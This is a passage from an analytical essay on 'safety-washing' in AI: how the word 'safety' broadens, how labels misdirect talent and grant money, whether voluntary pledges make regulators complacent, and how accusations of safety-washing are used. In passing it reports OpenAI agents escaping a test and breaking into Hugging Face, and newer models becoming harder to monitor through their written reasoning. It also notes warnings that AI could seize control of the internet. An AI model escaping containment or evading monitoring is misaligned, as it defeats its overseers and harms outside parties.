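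As a field grows, its words can become vaguer even if nobody stretches their meaning or disagrees about it. The conferences that Silva and Oduro studied published 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Many of the newer authors probably learned the word "safety" from different teachers and employers. Reorganisations can have the same effect. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team, which put "safety" in the name of the group's new team without necessarily changing anyone's work.

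Researchers could tell these causes apart by comparing what the same people write to funders, customers and colleagues over several years. Someone who deliberately stretches the word will change its meaning to suit the reader, while someone who honestly disagrees about its meaning will use it the same way with everyone. If the field's growth is the cause, newcomers will use the word differently from veterans. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for "safety".

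### A researcher who doubts the extinction arguments

Vaintrob's post lists using "safety" for qualities such as freedom from bias among the tactics of safety-washing. A commenter described a researcher who finds the arguments about extinction flimsy but thinks AI could do great harm, including causing deaths through faulty weapons or medical diagnoses, and whose team therefore works on the dangers of existing systems. The commenter shared this view and thought such people could fairly say they work on AI safety. The commenter feared that accusations of safety-washing would be used to attack anyone with a different opinion about the best approach, and Vaintrob agreed that this was a good point.

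The researcher is doing safety work in the broad sense, and largely in the engineers' sense too, since a wrong diagnosis can kill. She can work to prevent such deaths without believing that AI could cause extinction. If she tells a hospital, "We work on AI safety, mainly errors in diagnosis," she misleads no one. If, with the same opinions and the same work, she applies to a fund for preventing extinction and writes only "We work on AI safety," the fund may wrongly believe that her work is about extinction, and she ought to realise that.

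In a reply to the commenter, Vaintrob describes a more suspicious case, in which a company knows people worry about both sexist AI and catastrophe, finds catastrophe too hard, and works only on sexism while calling it "safety". That is safety-washing if it leaves people thinking the company is dealing with both. A company whose safety team studies only loss of control would mislead people in the same way if it advertised the team to a hospital worried about wrong diagnoses.

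### Narrower terms

Vaintrob suggested more specific terms, such as "existential safety", and the commenter liked the idea. Yudkowsky also wants separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks use it to lend fairly. Jha and colleagues ask researchers to specify what they are aligning and to what. Such terms would prevent some misunderstandings. The company with 50 safety researchers would have to say that four of them work on existential safety, and the fund would know that the diagnosis researcher had applied to the wrong place.

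But "existential safety" describes only the danger a project is about, not whether the project reduces it. A company could use the term for a filter that hardly works. The term would also be hard to keep narrow. If it covered only control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, it would fit 28 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 papers. The researchers who wrote the 761 interpretability papers could reasonably object that preventing an AI catastrophe requires understanding how models work. Red-teamers could make a similar case. Each extension would be sensible, and before long the new term would cover much of what "AI safety" covers now. If donors set aside money for existential safety, researchers would have another reason to ask for an extension.

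The meaning of "AI alignment" has already broadened. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase first appeared around 2016, in research on the dangers of very advanced AI. People now also use "alignment" for reducing made-up answers and for getting a model to describe pictures accurately. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) counts 32 papers that define alignment in terms of safety constraints, with "safety" covering bias and ethics, so "alignment" has become vague in the same way as "safety". "AI security" is also ambiguous. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that it can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the effects of advanced AI on national security. Yudkowsky and others have tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", whose meaning would be hard to broaden, but few people have adopted it.

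A full sentence is harder to stretch than a label. Fearnley and Habli recommend safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They think the broader meaning of "safety" could even improve safety cases, because developers would have to state which harms they had considered and whom they had protected. A company could write, "We measured how often our agent deletes files without permission on jobs longer than an hour." It could still lie about the result, but outsiders could repeat the measurement. A sentence like this is too long for a job title but would fit in a grant application or a product announcement.

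## Misdirected talent and funding

People sometimes commit years of work or millions of dollars because a job advertisement or a grant application contains the words "AI safety". If they want to reduce risk, the label is wrong, and the work does little good or makes things worse, the label has misdirected them. What that costs depends on what they would have done had they known better:

counterfactual loss = value of what they would otherwise have done − value of what they did

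### Two jobs and two grants

Suppose a researcher who wants to prevent AI accidents has two job offers. One is from a company that says its "agent safety" team prevents ten accidents a year per researcher. The team actually spends most of its time making agents faster, and she would prevent one accident a year there. The other is from an independent group that tests agents, where she would prevent four. She takes the company's job because she believes its claim.

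The loss is 4 − 1 = 3 accidents a year, rather than the gap of nine between the promise and the result, because neither job would have let her prevent ten. If her only other offer had come from a bank, where she would have prevented none, the false label would have done a little good. If her work on faster agents causes two more accidents a year than it prevents, the loss rises to 4 − (−2) = 6.

The loss also depends on who else would take each job. Suppose the testing group hires someone who prevents three accidents a year, one fewer than she would have, and the company's next choice would have prevented one, the same as she does. Her working at the company instead of the testing group then means only one fewer accident prevented each year.

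A funder with $1 million can make the same mistake. Suppose one applicant promises to prevent 20 accidents but would prevent none, while another promises less but would prevent eight. If the funder believes the first applicant, eight accidents that could have been prevented will happen. But if another donor then funds the second project with money that would have prevented five accidents elsewhere, the loss is five, and it falls on a project the misled funder may never have heard of. Counting mislabelled jobs and grants therefore gives only a rough idea of the damage.

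### Two people who changed course

MathiasKB, who commented on Scholl's 2022 post, took a policy traineeship that only looked useful, apparently without being deceived by anyone. Others in AI policy justified their jobs by saying they were building the field, encouraging better norms or getting into a position of influence. MathiasKB accepted that these indirect benefits are real, but thought people should be very sceptical of work with no promising direct benefits.

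Another commenter thought that people already applied this suspicion too freely, because indirect effects are often very large. The commenter's example was a billionaire who started a cryptocurrency exchange and then paid for AI safety research. The exchange was evidently FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, so the example now supports MathiasKB's view at least as well.

MathiasKB's comment is good evidence that people can misdirect themselves, but nobody could calculate a loss from it, because it leaves out what the traineeship achieved and what a better choice would have been.

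Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had joined mainly because of its reputation for safety, according to Antonin's *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026). The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had left OpenAI in search of a more cautious approach. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he can't have mistaken his own job for safety research. He also told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work is sincere. Anthropic's reputation did little to misdirect his talent if he would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI doing the same job, but it did more if he would have left the industry sooner.

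### Where safety fellows go

Most of what outsiders know about graduates of safety training programmes comes from the programmes themselves. Anthropic reports that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts of its Fellows Program joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. MATS, an independent mentoring programme, reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. An earlier MATS advertisement gives the same percentage and lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the employers, alongside independent groups such as METR. Bengio and other critics of the companies would object to counting jobs at the companies together with jobs at independent groups.

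MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Its table of 106 people implies that about 95% worked at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier companies, so at least three-quarters were counted in both groups. These percentages are unreliable because the written summary gives lower figures for safety organisations and successful alumni were more likely to respond, but they do show how easily one job can be counted as both safety work and frontier company work.

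*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports on an earlier survey, in which 78% of 72 respondents said they worked on alignment or on controlling AI systems. Three alumni said they worked on capabilities. Two of them were in pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those called the job "Alignment and pretraining". The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Anyone who sorted alumni by employer could have counted all three as safety workers.

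In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) relays reports that some people apply to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track into a frontier company. These applicants know what they are doing, but they may mislead the donors and mentors who help them, and they take places from other candidates. Douglas has also heard from people who feel that Anthropic's fellows mostly don't do safety work, but who don't want to antagonise the company by saying so. This is hearsay, but if it is accurate, applicants are missing the criticism that would help them most.

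None of these surveys measures counterfactual loss. To measure it, researchers would have to ask graduates which offers they turned down and then judge what each job achieved.

### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI models possible, asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He doesn't accuse them of lying. He says that he once fell into motivated reasoning himself. Because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, he came to believe that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would deal with them in time.

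Bengio argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with making the next model easier to ship. He thinks the companies have given safety research a lower priority while rushing towards AI that improves itself. He rejects their justification for speed, that China or a less moral American competitor would otherwise get there first, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate them in time.

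He also offers employees somewhere else to work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore recruiting as well as advising, though openly. He concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, especially that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

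Current staff don't seem to have published a direct reply. The closest is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's response to Coxon's resignation a month earlier. Antonin quotes him as saying that the company is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Someone who joins Hubinger's team after reading that could hardly claim to have been misled about the state of the company's alignment work.

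In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, make a more detailed case for working inside a company. They say that safety staff see risks before anyone else. Korbak had tried to find out why some of OpenAI's newer models were harder to monitor through their written reasoning, and was METR's technical contact when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders would have struggled to do either job. But the three also stress that staff need to be able to raise concerns and consult outside experts without fear, and they believe the handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to do so.

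People have moved both into and out of AI companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith announced a move from the largest funder of AI safety work to Anthropic, to help design the character of its model Claude.

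The effect of leaving a safety job at an AI company depends on who fills it. In a discussion of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* at AI companies, someone asked whether it would be better to have less competent people in these jobs. The reply was that this shouldn't be treated as an individual decision, and that if 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and similar groups stopped recommending jobs there, a whole community would notice that something was wrong.

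Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers. If one leaves, it hires someone nearly as good and little changes. If 60 leave at once, it can't replace them. It may then delay its next model, which would reduce the risk, or release it on schedule with 40 people checking it, which would increase the risk. Bengio and those who stay probably disagree more about which would happen than about anyone's sincerity. A critic in *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at the companies worked on safety* would prefer the companies to leave the "close-to-ceremonial" posts empty and admit that they are scaling up recklessly, but doesn't expect them to.

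Others think safety depends on careful companies staying ahead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, sides with the blogger Scott Alexander against immediate resignations and unilateral pauses. He argues that companies can bear the burden of monitoring and delays only if they have a lead, and that if the leaders stopped, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. Decker discloses that Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored his post. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, calls Alexander's essay the big debate of the week, and his reply to it has "Seems Deeply Confused" in the title. Decker's argument requires companies to use their lead to improve safety, and Bengio's main complaint is that they don't.

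### How much money, and who labels it

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main donors gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund runs a funding platform and appears in its own list.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the 2026 figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion | All catastrophic risks |
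| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | "AI resilience", including biology and young people; no list of grants yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target from a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit for all its causes, which include animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly risks from AI |
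| Eight smaller or newer donors | $32 million | $238 million | Varies |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | Some money appears twice |

The totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and they depend on what each donor calls safety. Manifund's total for Coefficient's 2025 giving combines two funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. The AI fund alone comes to $324 million, while Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building the field. Manifund's combined total and these two figures may all be accurate.

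Outsiders have to make similar choices. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each recipient one or two causes and calculates a funding range for each cause. For example, if $20 million went to groups that work only on AI and $10 million to groups that also work on biology, AI received between $20 million and $30 million, with a best guess of $25 million. This method sorts grants by topic, so it can't identify AI safety grants that paid for useless work.

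Nobody seems to have published an audit of how many safety grants went to mislabelled work. An auditor could draw 200 grants at random from a past year, compare each application with what the recipient did, and ask experts who don't know the funder whether the application described the work fairly. If the experts judged 20 of the 200 to be mislabelled, the true share would probably lie between about 6% and 14%. The experts would disagree about some grants, since safety research is hard to judge even with full information. To estimate how much good the misdirected money could have done, the auditor would also have to ask what each funder would have paid for instead.

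Without an audit, one can only give reasons to expect more mislabelling or less. Expected giving has roughly tripled in a year, and Scholl predicted more mislabelling under that condition. On the other hand, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that most of the large donors have been in the field for a long time, so they may be harder to fool. Some programmes are also very selective. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the 60 winners came from more than 800 applications. Such competition gives applicants a stronger reason to exaggerate, but also gives reviewers a reason to examine the work itself rather than rely on its label.

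Small grants are harder to protect because checking an application takes a larger share of the money. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, has given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, an average of about $7,000. If an expert charged $1,000 to check an application properly, checking them all would cost about a seventh of the total. The checks would be worthwhile only if they redirected more than a seventh of the money's value to better projects.

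### The X-Risk Sheet

Funders and readers can ask for an explanation of how work labelled as safety research improves safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide to analysing how research affects existential risk. Its X-Risk Sheet is a questionnaire for this analysis that authors attach to their papers. They answer questions about how the work is supposed to reduce the risk, which dangers it affects and whether its results rest on strong assumptions. Other questions cover why the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and how it might speed capabilities up. Authors answer some questions in writing and others by ticking a box.

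Bird Concept, the commenter who expected the sheet to encourage empty talk about safety, compared it to safety forms from undergraduate psychology classes. Most students ran the experiment they wanted, then adjusted the form just before the deadline to get faculty approval. Only the very conscientious took it seriously. Bird Concept also criticised a forecasting paper's completed sheet, which said better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI might cause. Bird Concept had given up similar work because it didn't seem to matter for alignment.

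Hendrycks's employee replied that critics can attack a written argument. Bird Concept's own criticism supports this, since it targeted something the researchers had written on their sheet. The employee added that authors can't adjust a published answer to suit each audience, and that standard questions make it harder for them to mention only the convenient points.

The reply works only if somebody reads the answers critically. The employee hoped that funders would, and admitted that no sheet could help funders who only check whether the boxes are ticked. A grant reviewer has money to protect and can reject an applicant for a weak answer. A conference reviewer with many papers to read has much less reason to argue about a page on existential risk. The sheet therefore seems more useful in grant applications and for papers that already claim to improve safety, where the employee wanted it, than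 as a requirement for everyone. Funders should also ask what will happen to the project if they don't fund it.

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether the sheet helps. They could give reviewers the same set of applications, including some capabilities projects described as safety work, and give half of the reviewers completed sheets as well. They could then check whether that half identifies more of the mislabelled projects without rejecting more of the good ones.

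### Good work that looks wrong

Funders can also lose by being too suspicious. Suppose a funder can make ten grants of $100,000. Ten conventional projects would prevent five accidents each, or 50 in total. Of ten odd-looking projects, nine would fail and one would prevent 100. A funder that refuses anything odd would therefore prevent 50 fewer accidents, and it would probably never know, because it can check on the projects it funded but not on those it rejected. An auditor reviewing a funder that chose the odd-looking projects would find nine of its ten grants wasted, even though they prevented more accidents overall.

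The evidence that this happens is suggestive. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100 to 200 mostly small grants a year, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. Manifund reports that the fund's departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. This friction reflects wariness about types of recipient, regardless of the project's quality. Astralis, one of the newer donors, accepts no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives, so an unknown researcher with a good idea may be unable to get either to consider it. Douglas says that Coefficient has never directly funded campaigns for a pause in AI development, which he attributes to a general preference for working with AI companies over opposing them.

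Some good projects go unfunded because the money runs out. In 2026 the initiative grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from that round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding those 58 would have cost roughly $1.8 million, about a thousandth of what the donors in Manifund's list expected to give that year.

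More independent funders would give unusual projects more chances. If five funders decide separately and each wrongly rejects a good but odd project 80% of the time, the chance that all five reject it is about 33% (0.8^5). But a mislabelled project with a 10% chance of fooling each funder would have a 41% chance of fooling at least one of them. SFF has tried a compromise for contested grants, asking outside organisations for opinions without giving them a veto. Funders could also tell each other why they turned a project down, which would expose more mislabelled projects but make funders more likely to copy each other's mistaken rejections.

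## Complacency among regulators

A misled funder wastes a grant, but a misled legislature can leave a whole industry without rules. The claim that safety-washing makes regulators complacent has four steps:

1. Companies make visible efforts on safety, such as publishing safety frameworks or signing pledges.
2. Voters and officials conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem.
3. Their support for binding rules falls.
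4. AI then does more harm than it would have done under those rules.

Social scientists have tested whether mild or voluntary measures lower support for strict ones, though on plastic packaging and carbon taxes rather than AI.

### Plastic packaging and carbon taxes

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with three groups that often demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Participants first said how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary reform by companies and answered the same question again. The reform was either deep (containers with 70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and either all or half of the companies would take part.

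Even modest reforms made all three groups less keen on the stricter law, particularly when the whole industry joined. In a plain-language summary, Malhotra (2019) reports the team's simulations, in which supporters of regulation dominated in 68% of cases with no voluntary reform, 16% if every company adopted a shallow reform, and 4% if every company adopted a deep one. A deep reform by only some companies made little difference.

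Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", but by the same figures, genuine reform is even more effective at preventing a law. The experiments varied what companies did and how many did it, but not their motives, so they give no reason to think that a sincere industry would reassure people less than a cynical one with the same policy.

These answers were about imaginary reforms, and asking people the same question twice may suggest that they should change their answer. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein mostly avoided the second problem in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019) by comparing separate groups. Participants decided whether to introduce a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Some could also choose a "nudge", a mild measure that steers people without forcing them. The nudge would give households a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.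 These participants could choose the nudge without giving up the tax.

| Participants | Mild measure | Support for the tax without it | Support for the tax with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people | Green energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| About 400 people | Green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 people | Retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Green energy nudge | 76% | 59% |

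(The graduates considered both policies, but in a different order. The 76% is for those who considered the tax first.)

A nudge about retirement savings had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies at once. The policy graduates in the wider study, over half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced public policy, were about as easily distracted as everyone else. The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the first experiment with 800 people. Support fell by about eight points in both versions of the question, and neither fall was statistically significant by itself.

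The last experiment is the most useful for thinking about AI. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. When the researchers also explained how little the nudge would reduce emissions, support for the tax was 72%. People liked the nudge about as much as before, but they no longer mistook it for a solution. An AI company could perhaps publicise its safety work without weakening support for regulation if it also said how much of the danger that work does not address.

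### Trust in AI companies

No equivalent experiment on AI seems to exist. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a similar design, telling some respondents that safeguards were in place and others that there were none. However, those safeguards were meant to protect an AI system from suffering rather than to protect people.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether people who trust AI companies tend to be less supportive of regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that, in a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, those who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. But in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, trust in technology firms had no significant relationship with support for regulation. The difference may come from the questions, which were about slowing AI down and banning some kinds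 of it in the American survey, and about whether AI requires regulation in the later one. Someone who trusts the companies can easily want rules without wanting a ban. Neither survey can establish causation, since people who dislike regulation in general may find it easier to trust companies.

The seven-country survey also found that people who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive of regulation. This suggests that visible safety work could instead make regulators less complacent. A legislator who reads in a safety framework that a company tests for risks such as bioweapons and loss of human control may start worrying about them for the first time. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack didn't reassure California, which later sued.

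### When losing a law does harm

Voluntary measures can reduce the chance of a law and still do more good than harm. Suppose a proposed law would prevent 100 serious accidents a year and has a 60% chance of passing. Companies then adopt voluntary measures that would prevent 30 accidents by themselves, and the law's chance of passing falls to 30%. If the law would require everything the companies are doing and more, the expected numbers of accidents prevented are:

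without voluntary measures: 0.6 × 100 = 60

with voluntary measures: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51

The voluntary measures lead to nine more accidents a year. If they prevented 50 accidents instead of 30, the second total would be 65 and everyone would be better off with them. The measures break even when they prevent about 43. If they were a pretence and prevented nothing, the total would be only 30.

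This harm doesn't depend on sincerity, so it is a poor guide to who is safety-washing, at least if the term is defined by intent. But it gives officials good reason to ask how well the measures work.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in other industries. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm that regulates itself to prevent public rules when it faces an active regulator, and activists who start boycotts to make such rules more likely. In this model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A delay of a few years might matter more for AI, which changes every few months, than for plastic packaging. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds that displacing public rules may benefit society under certain conditions, but this depends on firms making a genuine effort instead of greenwashing.

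### Promises before laws

Governments have used companies' promises on AI in several ways, and the official texts don't all point in the same direction.

In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three months later, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, so the commitments evidently hadn't persuaded his administration that no further action was needed. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The voluntary commitments remained, though Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only a little over half of what they looked for.

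The British government came closer to the complacency that critics fear. In its February 2024 response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, one of its conditions for legislating on the most capable models was that it lacked sufficient confidence that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. Under this policy, a company that appears to keep its promises makes a law less likely, even if it breaks them. The government did at least say what would change its mind, and it expected every country to need AI legislation eventually.

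Companies have asked for voluntary agreements to count in place of state rules. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to California Governor Gavin Newsom recommending that the state treat developers as complying with its requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI argued that overlapping rules would burden companies without making anyone safer. That can be true, but a developer can usually withdraw from a voluntary agreement more easily than it can avoid California's jurisdiction.

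Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act the following month. In the act's findings, the legislature noted that major developers already published safety frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting should be mandatory. The legislature thus used the voluntary practice as an argument for the law and drew most of the law's content from it.

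The act requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it will do about the danger, and how it protects the model from theft. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. With that exception, the ban is close to the definition of safety-washing based on care. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

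A law copied from company practice has the same weaknesses. Developers still choose their own thresholds. If a company replaces a strict rule with a looser one, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment, the act requires it to publish the new text with a justification, but not to keep the old rule. When Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. Complacency therefore doesn't explain the veto very well, though a critic could argue that the frameworks gave California a convenient, milder alternative.

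### "They have to self-police"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with technology executives, the clearest recent case of a government preferring promises to rules. According to CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the other signatories included the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes, it has no legal force.

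In Malhotra's terms, the accord is broad, because almost every leading American developer signed it, and fairly shallow, because the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If people react as they did to the plastic packaging reforms, an agreement like this should greatly reduce demand for a law. Trump seemed to react that way, telling reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

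But the text says that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into laws and regulations. Some of those involved weren't reassured either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the White House that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. Shri Narayanan, also at the university, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including on safety.

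Congress had been alarmed for weeks by then. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so even a binding federal rule could displace other protections.

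None of this had become law by the time of the accord. In mid-September the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill that he had tried to advance by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). One objection is enough to stop a bill under that procedure, so the failure is weak evidence of what most senators thought. A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who vowed to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

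The timing makes it doubtful that the accord caused the bipartisan talks to fail. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the stall on the morning of 29 September, hours before Trump announced the accord, though senators may have known it was coming. Many legislators were openly worried when the talks stalled, which doesn't look like complacency.

Officials outside Congress acted as if they distrusted the companies. Several states had sued OpenAI, and the FTC was investigating it and Anthropic. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic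 requirements for oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts his proposal with the American accord's focus on self-regulation.

The claim that safety-washing has made regulators complacent is hard to defend as a description of late 2026, because that summer's incidents seem to have frightened officials more than any safety framework had reassured them. It is more plausible that voluntary promises help politicians who already oppose regulation defend their position. Even if these politicians don't believe the companies are safe, they can tell worried voters that the companies have signed a pledge, and a sincere pledge serves that purpose at least as well as an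 empty one.

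## Accusations of safety-washing and the costs of cynicism

An accusation of safety-washing can be as useful to the accuser as a safety claim is to a company. Accusing, like promising or warning, is what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a speech act, something people do by speaking. An accusation that a company is faking its concern for safety damages its reputation and puts it under pressure to answer, whether or not the charge is true. A rival may win customers this way, and a politician may get an excuse to ignore the company's warnings.

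### Accusers on both sides

Some accusers think AI is gravely dangerous and the companies do too little about it. Others think the companies talk about grave danger to sell their products or shut out competitors. The second charge fits the definition of safety-washing less neatly, because a company that exaggerates how dangerous its models are isn't presenting them as safe. It does fit if the exaggeration makes the company look more careful than it is, or makes people think that rules favoring its business are necessary for safety.

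Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are purposely lying about safety (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). He thinks that the technology has plateaued and that the labs train the scary behaviour into agents that only look autonomous. He says the talk of doom props up the companies' valuations before they go public and gives them time to build something that matches the hype. VandeHei points out that Domyn competes with both companies.

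Sharka is unusual in alleging outright deceit, and his evidence is mainly his own experience building AI systems. He also says that AI systems only do what people tell them to, which is hard to reconcile with the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The companies answer that their fears come from private tests and from models Sharka has never seen. That may well be true, but it is a poor answer to a charge of lying because outsiders can't check it.

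In July 2026, US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the chipmaker Nvidia organised a letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic didn't sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic's absence fuelled accusations, including from the White House adviser David Sacks, that it was using safety to defend its business model. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He called instead for tighter control of chips, safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

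Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), by Mike Masnick, argues that Amodei's demand for a crackdown on distillation reveals his real motive. In Masnick's view, tests would catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, so the crackdown would add nothing to safety and would only handicap cheaper competitors. Masnick has no obvious product to sell, but he favors open models and has long hoped they will stop a few giant companies from controlling the web.

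His argument doesn't account for Amodei's main stated worry, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. American safety tests wouldn't stop such a government from using its own model, but making distillation harder might slow it down. Amodei could be wrong about this, and the policy would suit Anthropic, but it has a purpose that testing doesn't serve. Nvidia also has an interest in the dispute, because Amodei wants to limit where it can sell chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was already trading criticism with Amodei the previous summer, according to Fortune (2025).

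*Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) makes the opposite complaint. In September Amodei warned that AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet within a year, and called on the industry to slow down. Legum found his remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was reining in its own work. Legum writes for paying subscribers to a newsletter called Oligarch Watch, who presumably want to read criticism of oligarchs.

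Sacks, himself a venture capitalist, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). His complaint differs from Legum's, which was that the companies' warnings had too little to back them up. In the same article, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of extinction distracts from existing dangers, such as military AI systems that help kill people.

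Companies make accusations too, and one that markets itself as trustworthy benefits when customers doubt its rivals. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. In May 2025 Anthropic put up billboards around San Francisco that read "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama", and Fortune (2026) notes that many people took them as a dig at OpenAI.

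### A weapon against anyone who disagrees

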